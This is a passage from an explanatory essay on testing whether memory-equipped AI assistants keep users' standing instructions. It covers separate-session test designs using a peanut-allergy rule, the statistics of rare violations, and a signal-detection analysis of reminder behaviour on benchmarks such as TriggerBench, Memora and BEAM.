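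As models improve, careful wording and reminders will probably be the first measures to matter less, because they help a model interpret instructions it has already received. But a model can't follow a rule that the system never gives it. An external check is still justified for actions the user can't undo, even if mistakes are rare.

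## Measuring whether a standing instruction holds

Asking an assistant whether it remembers a rule tests only recall, and one safe recipe may be luck. A better test uses five requests, each in its own session. For the rule "Never suggest peanuts in anything I'm going to eat", they could look like this:

| Test | Request | What counts as a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | "Are there any foods you should never suggest to me?" | The answer names peanuts. |
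| Behaviour | "Recommend a Thai dish for tonight." | Nothing in the answer contains peanuts. |
| Exception | "Give me a satay recipe for my colleague's dinner. I won't be there." | The recipe includes peanuts as usual. |
| Withdrawal | "Give me the classic pad thai recipe", after the user has lifted the rule | The recipe includes peanuts, and the assistant doesn't mention the old rule. |
| No-memory control | The behaviour request, with memory switched off | There is no pass or fail. It shows how often peanuts appear without the rule. |

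The sessions have to be separate because the recall question puts the rule in the context window for everything that follows. An assistant may also save a new note during a test session, such as one about peanuts, so the tester should restore the memory store between runs, or use a new account, and leave the withdrawal test until last.

The control shows how much the rule reduces violations. Suppose peanuts appear in 40 of 100 answers without memory and in 10 of 100 with it. The assistant complies 90% of the time, but it would have complied 60% of the time anyway, so the rule prevented 75% of the violations. Comparing violation rates also avoids a problem with the utilisation rate, which can count a safe answer as a failure if it resembles the no-memory answer.

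### Locating the fault

| Results | Likely fault |
|---|---|
| Fails recall and behaviour | The system didn't record the rule, or lost it in storage. |
| Passes recall, fails behaviour | The fault lies in delivery, interpretation or application. |
| Fails recall, but beats the control on behaviour | The store may hold only a vague version of the rule, or the search may find it only for food requests. |
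| Passes recall, but does no better than the control on behaviour | Memory isn't affecting the answers, and any passes are luck. |
| Passes behaviour, fails the exception | The store has lost the rule's scope, or the model has ignored it. |
| Passes behaviour, fails after withdrawal | An old copy of the rule is probably still in the store. |

If the assistant passes the recall test but fails the behaviour test, the tester can repeat the behaviour request with the rule pasted in, much as Feng and colleagues did. If the assistant still suggests peanuts, it is failing to interpret or apply the rule correctly. If it now complies, the rule probably wasn't delivered to it in the original behaviour test.

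### A 95% success rate over twenty sessions

An assistant's answers vary, so the tester has to repeat each request. If an assistant keeps a rule with probability 0.95 in each session, independently of the others, the probability that it keeps the rule in all of 20 sessions is

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

Nearly two-thirds of users would therefore see at least one violation. But the same average can also come from rules that the assistant either always or never keeps. Suppose a tester tries 100 rules in 20 sessions each:

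| How the assistant behaves | Expected violations in 2,000 sessions | Rules never broken |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps every rule 95% of the time | 100 | About 36 |
| Always keeps 95 rules, never keeps the other 5 | 100 | 95 |

In the first case, a good result today is weak evidence of compliance next week. In the second, a user sees the problem in the first session and can reword the rule or add an external check. Coding agents' compliance with rule files looked more like the second case, though partly because of the measurement method. To distinguish the two, a tester has to report results for each rule as well as the overall average.

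Similar scores across repeated runs can also hide inconsistency on individual tasks. When Zhang and colleagues ran GPT-4.1 three times on the same 260 TriggerBench tasks, it scored 59.6%, 60.4% and 61.5%. Those scores don't show whether it passed the same tasks each time.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google, 2026) tested how consistently 18 models answered 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. On a single try, the five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time. When they had to be right across repeated tries and variants, their average fell to 86%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%.

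These questions don't test memory, and errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, so the size of the drop may not apply to standing instructions. The method still applies, so a tester should vary the behaviour request, for example by asking for a noodle dish, a dinner for two or a menu for a party, and count the rule as reliable only if the assistant follows it every time.

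### What 300 clean sessions establish

If 300 independent trials produce no violations, the formula used earlier for the shopping-cart experiment gives an upper 95% limit of 0.99% on the violation rate. For *n* trials without a violation, the limit is roughly 3/*n*. If the true rate were 1%, 300 trials would pass without a violation only about 5% of the time. A single violation in 300 trials raises the limit to about 1.6%.

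A 1% limit on the violation rate is good enough for an instruction about em dashes but not for one about an allergy. At that rate, someone who asks for a meal idea every day has a 97% chance of at least one violation in a year. To keep that yearly chance below 5%, the daily rate would have to be under 0.014%, and showing this would take about 21,300 trials without a violation. Hardly anyone will run that many, so for a serious allergy it makes more sense to check the ingredients with software or by eye.

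The trials also have to be independent. Asking for the same Thai dish 300 times reveals little about party menus. Sessions that share a faulty summary can all fail together, as in the inbox experiment, where five sessions used each summary. The result applies only to the product version tested.

### Separating good judgement from readiness to speak

An assistant can pass every behaviour test by applying its rules to everything. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people detect faint signals, separates the ability to tell two situations apart from the readiness to respond. It needs the false alarm rate and the hit rate, which is how often the assistant acts when it should. Sensitivity is

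*d′* = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false alarm rate)

where *z* converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve, so that *z*(0.5) = 0 and *z*(0.84) ≈ 1. A *d′* of 0 means that the assistant can't tell the situations apart at all. Readiness to respond is measured by

*c* = −½ [*z*(hit rate) + *z*(false alarm rate)]

A negative *c* means that the assistant tends to speak up, and a positive one that it tends to stay silent.

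The table applies this to TriggerBench's clean triggers and negative cases. For GPT-5.2 with high reasoning, *d′* is 2.09 − 0.15, or about 1.9, and for GPT-4o it is 0.33 + 0.94, or about 1.3.

| Model | Hits | False alarms | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, high reasoning | 98.2% | 56.1% | 1.9 | −1.1 |
| GPT-5.2, no reasoning | 89.8% | 57.1% | 1.1 | −0.7 |
| GPT-4o | 62.9% | 17.3% | 1.3 | 0.3 |

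GPT-5.2 with high reasoning is therefore better at telling the situations apart, and it also speaks up much more readily. If neither model were biased toward speaking up or staying silent (*c* = 0), GPT-5.2 with high reasoning would handle about 83% of each kind of case correctly, and GPT-4o about 74%. Without reasoning, GPT-5.2 is slightly worse than GPT-4o at telling the cases apart, and most of its lead in hits comes from speaking up more often.

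The same calculation shows that a sterner prompt made GPT-4o remind the user more often, but no better at judging when a reminder was relevant. When Zhang and colleagues told the model to remind the user at the slightest hint of relevance, its *d′* hardly changed, going from 1.4 to 1.3 on the smaller sample, while *c* moved from 0.5 to −0.5.

These values are rough, because the hits come from five categories of task and the negative cases from only three. The negative cases leave out appointments and interrupted work. For GPT-4.1, the published figures allow a comparison within two categories:

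| GPT-4.1 | *d′*, fact or rule mentioned in passing | *d′*, user also asks for a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Objects and temporary states | 1.1 | 3.2 |
| Rules and conditions | 2.6 | 3.2 |

The mixed figure for GPT-4.1 is 1.4, but the two categories differ widely. Asking for a warning improved the model's judgement in both, although the model gave a few more false alarms about objects. It caught every clean trigger in the object category, which would make *d′* infinite, so the calculation counts half a miss. Near 100%, small changes in the hit rate have a large effect on *d′*, so the two values of 3.2 are the least certain.

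In the peanut test, hits come from the behaviour requests, and false alarms come from the exception and withdrawal requests. The tester should use closely matched recipe requests for both, so that the kind of task doesn't cause a difference between the hit and false alarm rates.

### Requests that don't give the rule away

A behaviour test is too easy if the request repeats the rule's words. Li and colleagues filtered such pairs out of LoCoMo-Plus, and a user can do much the same by hand. The user can write requests that share no important word with the rule, then drop any that the no-memory control answers safely every time.

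The request also shouldn't reveal that it is a test. The original LoCoMo benchmark gives the model the question type in advance, and Li and colleagues found that this changes the pattern of scores, with the largest gains on questions about time and questions designed to provoke an invented answer. Similarly, "Remember my preferences and suggest a dish" would test whether the assistant responds to a reminder.

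### Scoring withdrawn rules and partial successes

Most memory benchmarks reward an answer for including the right information, and they don't penalise it for also using something the user has withdrawn. Uddin, Shubham and colleagues (2026), in *From Recall to Forgetting*, introduced a benchmark called Memora that does. It simulates ten users for a week, a month or three months, while they change and delete preferences, activities and goals. Each question has one list of things the answer must include and another of outdated things it must leave out. The score is

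score = max(0, *P* − λ(1 − *A*))

where *P* is the share of the first list that the answer includes, *A* is the share of the second list that it correctly leaves out, and λ is the second list's share of all the items.

Suppose a user who has lifted an old ban on peanuts wants a dinner plan that is vegetarian, quick and enough for two. An answer that meets these three current requirements but still applies the ban has *P* = 1, *A* = 0 and λ = ¼, so it scores 0.75, whereas ordinary scoring would give it full marks.

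The penalty reduced the memory systems' combined scores, out of 300, by an average of 18 points after a week of conversations and 29 after three months, so the systems relied more on outdated information as their stores grew. In the one-month test, it also moved the memory system Nemori ahead of two systems that had scored higher without it. Uddin and colleagues examined 25 bad recommendations from the best memory system and traced 16 to outdated memories. In one case, the system suggested a historical biography to a user who had moved from non-fiction to contemporary fiction.

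Combined scoring is still too lenient for standing instructions, because an answer that breaks one serious rule can earn most of the marks by getting everything else right. A tester should therefore report violations of active rules and uses of withdrawn ones separately.

Partial credit causes a similar problem in BEAM, a benchmark of 100 simulated conversations of up to 10 million tokens. Tavakoli, Salemi and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond a Million Tokens*, had people break each ideal answer into small criteria. A language model then gives 0, 0.5 or 1 for each criterion, and the score is the average. BEAM tests instructions and preferences separately, with two questions on each per conversation. These are the scores when the models received the whole conversation, or as much of its latest part as fitted in the context window:

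| Approximate length in tokens | Llama 4 Maverick, instructions | Llama 4 Maverick, preferences | GPT-4.1-nano, instructions | GPT-4.1-nano, preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 41.2% | 45.0% | 42.5% | 43.7% |
| 500,000 | 40.3% | 56.0% | 24.4% | 45.0% |
| 1 million | 44.0% | 53.5% | 22.6% | 43.5% |
| 10 million | 25.0% | 29.1% | 7.5% | 17.5% |

Both models followed instructions less well than preferences at every length, though the gap was sometimes small. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the decline with length matters more than the exact percentages. Because the scoring gives partial credit, which suits preferences better than bans, a score of 44% could mean that a model fully obeyed 44% of the instructions or that it partly obeyed nearly all of them.

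### Programs, model judges and people

A program is the best way to check a rule about particular characters or words, such as a ban on em dashes. It works much less well for comparing an answer with a reference answer. The reference answers in LoCoMo average about five tokens, and Li and colleagues found that the usual text-matching scores were highest for models whose answers were about that long. A correct answer written as a full sentence scored lower because it was longer.

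Word matching can also produce scores that are too low or too high. In TriggerBench, a program that checked for required words gave GPT-5.2 with high reasoning 91% on clean triggers, while a model judge, which also accepted paraphrases, gave it 98%. On overloaded triggers, the program gave Qwen3-32B 19%, while the judge gave it 13%. Word matching can score too high because an answer can mention a pet's insulin, for example, without reminding anyone to give it.

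Model judges handle paraphrases better but need careful instructions. The judge in LoCoMo-Plus passes an answer that acknowledges the earlier remark or adapts to it, so it might pass an answer that notes a rule and then breaks it. On a sample of LoCoMo-Plus verdicts, two people agreed with each other more closely (0.90 on a scale up to 1) than either did with the judge (0.80 and 0.82). Replacing the judge with another model changed the scores of six models by 0.7 to 3.3 points.

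Human annotators also make mistakes. In one case, both annotators rejected a correct answer about the day of a charity race because the reference answer was wrong, but the model judge detected the error. For Memora, Uddin and colleagues used a majority vote of three models, which agreed with people 88.3% of the time.

That may be enough to compare systems, but it is far too imprecise to measure rare violations. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 answers break a rule, and that a judge catches 9 of them but also wrongly flags 5% of the other 990. The judge would report about 59 violations, nearly six times the true number. For the peanut rule, a program can flag every answer with an ingredient that might contain peanuts, and a person can then read all of those and a random sample of the rest.

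Judging when an assistant should stay silent is harder than judging when it should give a warning. In TriggerBench, two of the researchers disagreed on 1 of the 80 cases that called for a warning and 2 of the 24 that called for silence. Zhang and colleagues add that everyday users may have different views about when an assistant should speak up.

### Simulated and real users

All these benchmarks rely on simulated conversations, because real ones contain private information and would require someone to record every change of mind over several months. In a simulation, the researchers know exactly which rules are in force on any day. Uddin and colleagues argue that real users would be harder still, since they contradict themselves and often imply a change without stating it.

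That may be right about each change, but Memora's users also make changes unusually often. They have about 22 sessions a day, and roughly a third of the operations on their memories are updates or deletions. A real user with six stable rules could be much easier to serve. Rules from real coding sessions also survived compaction far more often than rules that researchers inserted into long histories.

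Two raters scored the realism of BEAM's simulated conversations at 4.57 out of 5. Both had computer science backgrounds, and they read only parts of each conversation because the whole was too long. Their ratings show that the text sounds natural, but they don't show that real users give instructions in the same way or as often.

A company could combine the two approaches, running thousands of trials with simulated users and using volunteers to check whether the results hold for real people. The volunteers would use their own rules and mark any answer that broke a rule they still wanted, or applied one where they didn't want it. They would mark the answers themselves because only the user can say for certain whether "never suggest peanuts" was meant to cover a colleague's dinner.
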